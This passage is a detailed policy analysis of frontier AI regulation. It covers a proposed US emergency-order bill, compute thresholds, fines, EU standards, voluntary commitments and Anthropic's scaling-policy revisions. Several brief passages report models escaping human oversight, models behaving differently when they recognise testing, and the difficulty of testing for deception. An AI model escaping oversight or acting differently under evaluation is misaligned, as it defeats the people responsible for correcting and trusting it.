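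The bill's most forceful provision is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes two stages. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

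Such an order could stop a training run, which the EU's power to take a model off the market can't do. But the catastrophe must be "imminent", so an official who sees a dangerous trend but can't show that a catastrophe is present or impending could not issue an order. The section would also limit the government, because no federal body could restrict a frontier model on these grounds by any other means.

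In exchange, the states would lose most of their power in this field. The bill would stop them from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases.

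The state laws are safe for now. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill has six sponsors, three from each party, and has not moved since the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. In September the parties in Congress were still far from a consensus and President Trump opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Unfinished bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats have since won both chambers, so supporters could reintroduce the bill under friendlier leadership, but Trump could still veto it.

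### China's checks before release

None of these Western laws requires a developer to get official permission before releasing a model. China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, come closer. They require a company to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion, a category that includes most general-purpose chatbots.

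A technical document from 2024 describes the tests the company must run. The company must keep a bank of test questions, draw at least 1,000 at random and show that at least 90% of the model's answers are acceptable. It must also use a separate set of questions to check that the model refuses what it should. Officials can then put their own questions to the model before accepting the filing.

A regulator that acts before release doesn't have to recall a model, which matters especially for open-weight models. The regulator also doesn't have to prove harm, because the company cannot launch until the filing is complete.

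But the checks mostly concern what a chatbot says, including whether it respects "core socialist values", rather than what the model can do. A model could give 1,000 acceptable answers and still be very good at breaking into computers. The measures also exempt research and any service that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally for months without undergoing the checks.

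### Why the laws count computation

All the Western laws use a compute threshold because it is easy to apply. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight in the model and each token of training text. A model with 400 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is well above the EU's line and well below the American one. (The formula needs adjusting for models that use only some of their weights for each token.)

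A developer can calculate how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, so it knows which duties will apply. A regulator can roughly check the figure from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Neither would be possible if the threshold were based on how dangerous a model is, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

The amount of computation used to train a model is only loosely related to the harm it might cause. Claude Fable 5.2 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5.2, fall on the same side of any compute threshold, yet a user can do far more damage with Mythos. When Moonshot filtered hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, it changed what the model could do without necessarily changing how much computation training took.

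The mismatch grows over time. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and a model with that ability would then be far below the American threshold. Distillation can reduce the computation further. Developers can also get better results by running a finished model for longer on each problem, which uses computation after training.

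According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 warned that a threshold nobody could update might come to cover routine models while missing smaller ones that reached worrying abilities more efficiently.

The EU has the best approach to thresholds so far, since the Commission can raise or lower its threshold and can designate individual models below it. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but never lower them. This is hard to defend, because the bill also requires officials to consider advances in efficiency, which are the main reason a threshold might need to come down. The one-way rule does protect small companies from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach, but a power to designate individual models would address that concern better.

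A compute threshold is still a reasonable way to decide whom to question first, but it is misleading when a law treats every model below it as safe.

### What the penalties amount to

Suppose a developer breaks one of these laws for 90 days. Its revenue is 10 billion a year, or about 27 million a day, with euros and dollars treated as equal for simplicity.

| Rule | Calculation | Maximum fine | Time needed to earn it |
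|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of 10 billion | 300 million | 11 days |
| California SB 53, one violation | 1 million | 1 million | 53 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, one ordinary violation | 90 × 1 million | 90 million | 3.3 days |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | 90 × 10 million | 900 million | 33 days |

California's maximum penalty is very small for a company of this size. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains that the state's Attorney General enforces it. The Attorney General could find several violations, but three of them, such as an unpublished framework, a false statement and an unreported incident, would bring the total to only $3 million.

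The EU's cap rises with the developer's revenue, while the federal maximum rises with each day of the breach. The Commission must consider duration when it sets a fine, but duration doesn't change the cap. In this example, a breach would have to last 300 days for the federal maximum to reach the EU's. If the developer's revenue were 50 billion, the EU cap would rise to 1.5 billion and the federal maximum for a 90-day breach would stay at 90 million.

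These are maximum fines, and regulators often impose smaller ones. More importantly, the figures don't reflect the chance that a breach goes undetected. If a developer thinks it has a one in ten chance of getting caught, the EU's maximum fine has an expected cost of 30 million, which may be less than what it would lose by delaying a profitable model by a few days. Better inspection would deter such a developer more than a bigger fine would.

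The table also leaves out the Commission's power to stop sales. If a fifth of the developer's revenue came from the EU, it would lose about 490 million in sales during a 90-day ban there, well above the maximum fine. This power gives the Commission considerable leverage even if it never bans anything. But officials will hesitate to use it, because a ban would hurt every European business that relies on the model.

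The maximum fines also don't include lawsuits from victims, damage to the company's reputation or lost government contracts. Under California's law, these probably matter more than the fine. A developer that published a safety framework and then ignored it would give its opponents strong evidence against it.

### Should companies write their own rules?

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, citing bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three state laws. People disagree about whether these frameworks are enough.

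John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, thinks a transparency law is the right place to start. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), he argues that AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track", while a transparency law can hold developers to their own safety commitments. The early rules built around pretraining dated quickly, which supports his argument.

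Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, make a related case for SB 53 in a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They describe an "evidence dilemma": if governments act early they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies disclose what they do and why, officials check the claims, and later laws can build on what they learn. (Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. One writer now works at Anthropic, another at the California office that receives the incident reports, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI.)

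A coalition of 20 organisations disagrees. In a letter to US Senate leaders dated 16 September 2026, which ARI (2026) published, they ask that any federal law let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. They also want independent evaluations to be mandatory and states to remain free to go further than Congress. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, a transparency law, also signed, which suggests that he doesn't consider transparency sufficient.

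The coalition's main argument is that self-written rules create poor incentives, because a company can write a rule it already meets and rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let a developer make a major change to its framework as long as it published a justification within 30 days. A company can also be candid about weak protection, as Anthropic is when it describes sophisticated state hackers as "out of scope". A transparency law rewards that candour without directly improving the protection.

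Bailey's side can reply that a government standard isn't necessarily stricter or better. Officials know less than developers about what works, and a company that meets every requirement of an outdated standard has a good excuse for doing nothing more. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare developers, which puts some pressure on the weakest. And the laws do bind developers in one respect, because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own framework.

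The coalition can answer that much of the evidence now exists. The letter cites the summer's incidents, in which models escaped human oversight and committed what it calls cybersecurity crimes. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that such risks are now documented rather than hypothetical, and that more legislation should follow SB 53. Anyone who defends transparency on the grounds that governments need to learn before they regulate has to accept that at some point governments will have learned enough to require something.

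The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a government can set a standard without prescribing engineering details. For example, it can require that a developer's defences withstand a staged theft. The FRONTIER Act partly takes this approach by making Commerce officials set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year.

The existing laws differ in whether an official can reject a bad plan. In California, the Attorney General can penalise a developer that fails to publish a framework, lies about it or breaks it, but not one that publishes a weak framework and follows it. In the EU, the Commission can evaluate the model and order the developer to reduce a serious risk, even if the developer's plan allowed it. That power addresses the coalition's complaint about companies setting their own terms and much of Bailey's worry about outdated rules,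 since an order can target a specific model and danger.

However, it needs officials who can tell a good plan from a bad one and defend their judgement in court. The EU already has the legal power but lacks these officials, and hiring them would probably strengthen the AI Act more than raising its fines would.

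## What do technical standards add, and why do they come late?

Officials who want to reject a company's plan need something to measure it against, but the AI Act deliberately leaves terms such as "adequate" undefined. Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies.

### From request to legal force

A European standard that supports a law normally goes through six steps:

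1. The Commission sends a request that lists the legal requirements the standard should cover. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies.
2. A committee writes a draft. The AI committee, JTC 21, consists of experts appointed by the national bodies. Commission officials attend as observers but don't draft or vote.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry, where national bodies vote on it and outsiders can send comments.
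4. The committee deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. Their members in 34 countries must adopt it as a national standard without changing it.
6. The Commission checks the text against the law. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The standard has no special legal effect until the last step, citation, which makes it a harmonised standard with a "presumption of conformity". This presumption moves the burden of proof onto the authorities, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. For example, if a company that sells software for ranking job applicants uses its own method, it has to convince an inspector that the method meets the Act, but if it follows a cited standard, the inspector has to show that the software does not meet the Act.

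The presumption covers only the legal requirements listed in an annex to the standard. Companies may comply without following the standard. If the European Parliament or a member state objects, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

### One duty, from the Act to the clauses

EN 18286 is the first standard written for the AI Act to complete all six steps. It covers Article 17, which requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as hiring software, to run a quality management system. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market, and it must have written policies and procedures for keeping the product within the law. Because the duty depends on high-risk use, it doesn't apply to a frontier model as such.

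Article 17 lists thirteen things the system must include. The table matches most of them to clauses in the October 2025 draft of the standard, as reproduced in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from iTeh Standards, which sells standards.

| What Article 17 requires | Clause in the draft of EN 18286 |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | 4.4 Strategy for regulatory compliance |
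| Procedures for design and development | 8.3 Inception, design and development |
| Tests before, during and after development | 8.4 Verification and validation |
| Data management | 8.5 Data management |
| Risk management | 8.1 Actions to address risks |
| Monitoring after the product is on sale | 9.4 Post-market monitoring |
| Reports of serious incidents | 9.5 Reporting serious incidents |
| Record-keeping | 4.5 Documented information |
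| Resources, including security of supply | 7.1 Resources and 9.2 Supply chain |
| Defined responsibilities for managers and staff | 5.3 Roles, responsibility, and authorities |

The compliance strategy shows what the standard adds. The Act covers it in a single item, which the draft expands into five elements that the provider must write down, including a data strategy and plans for monitoring and incidents. The provider must also show how it will meet each of the Act's essential requirements, which range from human oversight to cybersecurity. It can use a cited harmonised standard, "common specifications" written by the Commission, some other standard, or its own solution. The draft gives the example of a fall-detector maker that relies on a technique it developed in-house after a detailed risk assessment.

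A company that follows EN 18286 today is presumed to meet the legal requirements for its management system. It still has to show for itself that its data, human oversight and cybersecurity are good enough, because the other harmonised standards aren't finished and the Commission has not written common specifications. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard with the words "This standard changes everything", which considerably overstates its effect.

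### Why the standards are late

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates the request and moves the deadline to August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC approve shortcuts and aim for the end of 2026 |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
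| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes the amendment that postpones the high-risk duties |
| 14 October 2026 | The citation of EN 18286 takes effect |

The last date comes from Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, which links it to Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026) also gives October as the month of publication and reports that the other standards were still in development.

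The Commission requested standards in ten areas, and nine are missing: risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking a system against the Act).

The original deadline was unrealistic. It gave the committee 23 months, but the Commission estimates that a European standard takes six years on average (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). EN 18286 took about 41 months from request to citation, which was 18 months late but still faster than average. The Commission also sent its first request before the Act was final, so the experts began drafting while the Act's text could still change.

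The committee's size probably contributed to the delay. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries and heated arguments over working methods and who could take part. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. According to the European Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, they found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

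The shortcuts of October 2025 addressed speed more than quality. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a draft that did well at public enquiry would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. A standard could therefore be published with a flaw that a reviewer had already pointed out. EN 18286 seems not to have skipped the vote, since its catalogue entry records one that closed on 11 June 2026.

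The missing standards helped delay the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, gives the late standards as one reason compliance was harder than expected. The delay makes some sense, because companies would otherwise have had to guess what inspectors would accept. But it sets an awkward precedent. If late standards postpone a law, a company that dislikes the law benefits when its experts on the standards committee work slowly. There is no evidence that anyone has done this on purpose, but a private committee shouldn't have that much influence over when a law applies.

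The Commission could remove the incentive by writing common specifications itself whenever a deadline is missed. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so for AI. In October it proposed a reform of the whole system, with firmer deadlines, a clearer role for common specifications and documents that companies could use while they wait for standards. It expects these changes to cut the average time from six years to four. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree.

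### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

Companies that want guidance now can use two older documents. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, divides risk management into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (identify the context and risks), measure and manage.

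| | EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published | July 2026 | December 2023 | January 2023 |
| Purpose | Compliance with the AI Act | Responsible management of AI, in line with the organisation's own objectives | Management of AI risks |
| Who checks compliance | Usually the provider itself | An outside auditor, if the company wants a certificate | Nobody, unless the company arranges it |
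| Legal effect in the EU | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 | None | None |

The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve for Article 17 and decided that it could not. It found basic differences in the aim of the two management systems and in what they mean by "risk". ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk broadly, as the effect of uncertainty. The draft of EN 18286 defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people's health, safety or rights, or to property or the environment. If hiring software wrongly rejects disabled applicants, a company using the international standard might record the risk as a lawsuit or bad publicity. Under the European standard, the risk is the harm to the applicants, even if none of them ever sues. (ISO/IEC 42001 does also ask companies to assess effects on individuals and society, so the difference is one of emphasis, but it matters when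 a company decides how much risk to accept.)

The NIST framework is free and offers no official certificate, but California and Texas have given documents like it some legal weight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how their safety frameworks take account of national and international standards. Texas protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially follows NIST's guidance for generative AI or a similar recognised framework.

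### How a certified company can ship a dangerous model

All three documents are mainly about how a company works. An auditor who certifies a company to ISO/IEC 42001 checks that it has policies, assesses risks, keeps records and does what its policies require. The auditor doesn't measure how dangerous the company's models are.

A developer can follow its testing process correctly and still release a dangerous model. For example, it might write 500 questions to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and decide to release the model if it answers fewer than half correctly. The model answers 45% correctly, a manager signs the form, and the auditor finds no problems. But the questions may have covered obscure facts that a weapon-maker would never need, or the testers may not have tried to get around the model's refusals.

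The draft of EN 18286 distinguishes "verification", which shows that a product meets the specified requirements, from "validation", which also shows that those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. The developer in the example verified its model but didn't validate it. A good auditor might ask why the developer chose those questions and that pass mark, but the standard doesn't provide better ones.

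A performance standard might require that a filter let through fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous requests. To show this with 95% confidence, the filter would have to block about 3,000 dangerous requests in a row, because a filter that failed exactly one time in 1,000 would pass this test only about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). Anyone with access could repeat the test. But the result would hold only for requests like those in the test, and attackers look for different ones.

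The Commission normally prefers standards about products. Under its review checklist, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company. EN 18286 covers both competence and resources because Article 17 is about the company. Performance tests fit better in the missing standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so the one finished standard covers only a small part of what an inspector would want to know about a product.

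Certificates have the same limits for frontier developers. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, well before it conceded the gaps in its security. A company can manage its risks in an orderly way and still accept large ones. But good records help after a failure, because a developer that doesn't know which tests it ran will struggle to explain the failure or prevent another.

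### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the public to know who employs the experts, which clients the consultants represent and what the committee discusses.

The Commission replied that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts, according to a survey by one of the committee's task groups. It added that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the consumer body ANEC contributed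 from the start.

The survey answers this only in part. It relied on experts to describe themselves, and an "independent" may be a consultant with industry clients. Outsiders can't check these descriptions, because even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. A large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for years, which most charities can't afford, although the EU funds some of them to take part.

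The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman credited the Commission with a meaningful review of standards before it approves them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open. That assessment seems right but incomplete. The Commission can reject a bad draft, but the public still can't see who argued for which clause, and some of those clauses will affect people's rights.

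Access to the finished standards has also been disputed. Standards bodies hold the copyright and sell copies, so people have had to pay to read documents that have legal effect. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free access to several standards on toy safety and took it to court when it refused. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled in their favour. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

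The Commission applies the ruling only to standards it has already cited, so the public gains a right to read a standard only when it is too late to influence it. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

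The Commission's October proposal would put standards developed under EU law in free public repositories. This would resolve most of the complaint about finished texts, but sales help pay for developing standards, and that income would have to be replaced. If the companies on the committees replaced it, their influence might grow.

### Should frontier models have standards yet?

Despite these problems, a common standard is useful because it gives people in different companies and countries the same definitions, which the American state laws on incidents show can't be taken for granted. A standard can also spread beyond the countries whose law it supports. CEN's members include the British, Swiss and Turkish standards bodies, and the British body, BSI, announced EN 18286 in July in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), although the AI Act is not British law. Without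 an outside standard, auditors can only check a developer against its own promises. A court deciding whether a company was careless can compare its conduct with a published standard instead of relying on rival experts.

None of this has reached frontier models in the EU. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. The best reason to wait is that a standard records what experts already agree on, and they agree on little about these models. For example, there is no accepted test for whether a model would deceive its developer, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The Commission's checklist requires reproducible tests that show compliance objectively, and it would be difficult to make a deception test that meets this requirement today.

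A premature standard could also do harm. Once the Commission cited it, a developer could gain the presumption of conformity by passing a weak test. An authority with a small staff would then have to prove that the model was unsafe despite passing. Correcting the standard might take years. At the average pace, a standard requested when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 would arrive in 2029.

But this argument applies to some parts of frontier safety much more than others. Engineers already know a lot about restricting access to model weights, keeping logs and measuring how quickly a system shuts down. Standards bodies could start with these, as NIST has begun to do with its draft guidance on data centres, and leave tests of a model's intentions until the science improves. For now the Commission points developers to its code of practice, which doesn't carry the presumption of conformity.

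## Do codes of practice and voluntary commitments change what companies do?

The EU's code of practice is the most detailed set of promises that frontier developers have signed. Many of them have also made pledges to governments and published their own safety frameworks.

These commitments differ mainly in what happens when a company fails to keep them. A company that breaks a pledge to a government risks bad publicity and little else. A developer that can't meet its own safety framework can rewrite it, although California now penalises a large developer that violates its published version. A company that ignores the EU code still has to obey the AI Act, and the Commission can fine it for breaking the Act.

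The evidence suggests that voluntary commitments work best when they are cheap to keep or help sell the product, and worst when they are expensive to keep and outsiders can't check whether the company has kept them.

### Pledges to governments

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks and mark AI-generated audio and images. But the White House created no system for checking whether they kept these promises.

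In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did some of that checking. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it met them. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

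The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with four. The results for individual promises varied even more:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report what the model should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
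| Test for all the risks named in the pledge | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. Many of them passed by default because they don't make audio or images, but the eight that do still averaged 84%. They did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right. Only five companies scored anything and none met more than two of the three indicators, so the average can't exceed 10 out of 48, or 20.8%.)

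A company has good commercial reasons to describe what its model can do. Protecting weights is expensive and customers rarely notice it, so one would expect this contrast if the pledges themselves had little effect on what companies do.

However, the study measured what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. The scores could be too low, because most of the commitments didn't include a promise to publish anything and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. They could also be too high. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through a partnership with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic shared the top score for protecting model weights, but later security assessments found weaknesses at OpenAI and Anthropic.

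The study also can't show whether the pledges caused any of the good behaviour. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies, but these six may have been more careful to begin with. Wang and colleagues suspect something similar of the earliest signatories, who also scored higher, and recommend that companies report what they changed after signing.

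The pledge that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 is easier to check. Sixteen companies initially promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By March 2026, 12 companies had one, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, so at least four of the original 16 had not kept their promise a year after the deadline. But most had, and a published framework gives outsiders something specific to hold the company to, at least until the company changes it.

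### What happens when a framework becomes inconvenient

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The policy implied that Anthropic would pause development if it couldn't introduce them in time.

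This policy seems to have changed what Anthropic did. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to build classifiers that block requests related to chemical and biological weapons, and the company activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic is judging its own policy, but the classifiers exist and outsiders have attacked them. The policy didn't guarantee that the classifiers stayed on, and contractors' chats went without them for eleven months. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

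Anthropic has also changed the policy repeatedly, as Anthropic's own version history shows:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic extends the time between rounds of testing from three months to six, after finishing a round three days late |
| May 2025 | It excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that its new security standard must withstand |
| February 2026 | It rewrites the policy and drops the implied commitment to pause |
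| April 2026 | It lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the company's board, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| May 2026 | It revises the threshold for models that could help create new biological or chemical weapons |

Some of these changes were reasonable. Anthropic argued that the three-month interval led to rushed, lower-quality tests, and the April change made the policy stricter. The May 2025 change, which Anthropic called a minor revision, is harder to defend because it narrowed the security standard in the same month that the standard first applied to a model.

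The February 2026 rewrite was much larger. Under the old policy, future models would have required security that could stop state-backed thieves. That requirement is now a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to meet alone. Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite:

- Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
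- The US federal government had done little about AI safety, and politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- The safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND's own report describes its highest security level as "currently not possible".

These reasons are connected by competition. Semafor reported that an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund also argue that the old policy gave a company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force the company to pause.

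In his critical commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi concludes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he credits it for doing so openly. Williams and Freund also disliked the new policy at first but later came to see it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because a footnote in the old policy let it weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a comparable clause to its own framework in April 2025.

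Williams and Freund are probably right that an honest policy is better than a promise the company won't keep. But their argument is also a serious criticism of voluntary frameworks. The most important promise a developer could make is to stop for safety's sake, and the developer best known for making it decided that it couldn't stop alone.

Anthropic has replaced its old commitments with a risk report, published every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it doesn't promise to meet. It has met some of them. One goal was to build an internal method that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether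 it had been met.

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay that also proposed principles for legislation (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). This is a point in favour of the company, but not of voluntary commitments, because no commitment required the pause. The old policy also covered development, whereas this pause applies only to general release, and Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

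### How the EU code works

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and public bodies took part. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, after nine months and three earlier drafts. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that it was due in May, but it still took less than a quarter as long as the European standard EN 18286.

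The code has three chapters. The ones on transparency and copyright are for every developer of a general-purpose model. The chapter on safety and security is only for developers of models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, divide this chapter into ten commitments, which amount to the following process:

1. The developer writes a safety framework. For each main risk, it defines measurable levels of danger, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and describes the safeguards that each level would require.
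2. It identifies the risks of its model. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people.
3. It tests the model, works out how harm could happen and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before it goes ahead.
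5. It protects the model against misuse and theft. Its security must take account of insiders and of outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.
6. It sends the AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable. The report must include the results of the relevant tests and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each.
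7. It monitors the model after release, reports serious incidents and updates its report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable.

The code's deadlines for incident reports are more specific than the Act's "without undue delay". A developer has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code counts the theft of a model's weights as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody gets hurt, so it covers a case that the California and New York laws do not.

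The fourth step is the weakest part because the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. The developer has to justify its criteria and set them in advance, which makes them harder to change just before a release. But two developers could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both follow the code.

The AI Office receives the full framework and reports, but signatories have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Journalists and researchers will struggle to tell whether signatories are keeping their commitments.

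### What a company gains by signing

Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act let developers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but only developers that follow such a standard get a presumption of conformity. The code states that following it isn't "conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission can therefore find that a developer that followed every clause of the code has still broken the Act, without having to rebut a presumption of conformity.

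Signing still has practical benefits. The European Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), so those providers know roughly what officials will ask. The AI Office also said it would treat signatories that needed time to carry out all the measures as acting in good faith. The Commission expects providers that don't sign to show that they comply by other adequate means and to explain how.

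Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatures. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, and all the large developers that originally signed are still on the list. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

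The EU also has a separate code on marking AI-generated content, which it published in June 2026, and the pattern of signatures is different:

| Company | General-purpose AI code | Content-marking code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Whole code | Signed |
| Amazon, IBM | Whole code | Not listed |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Not listed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
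| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Not listed | Not listed |

The content-marking code helps companies meet a legal duty that began to apply on 2 August 2026. In one section, companies that provide AI systems agree to use several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The other section is for organisations that use AI systems and have to label deepfakes and some published text.

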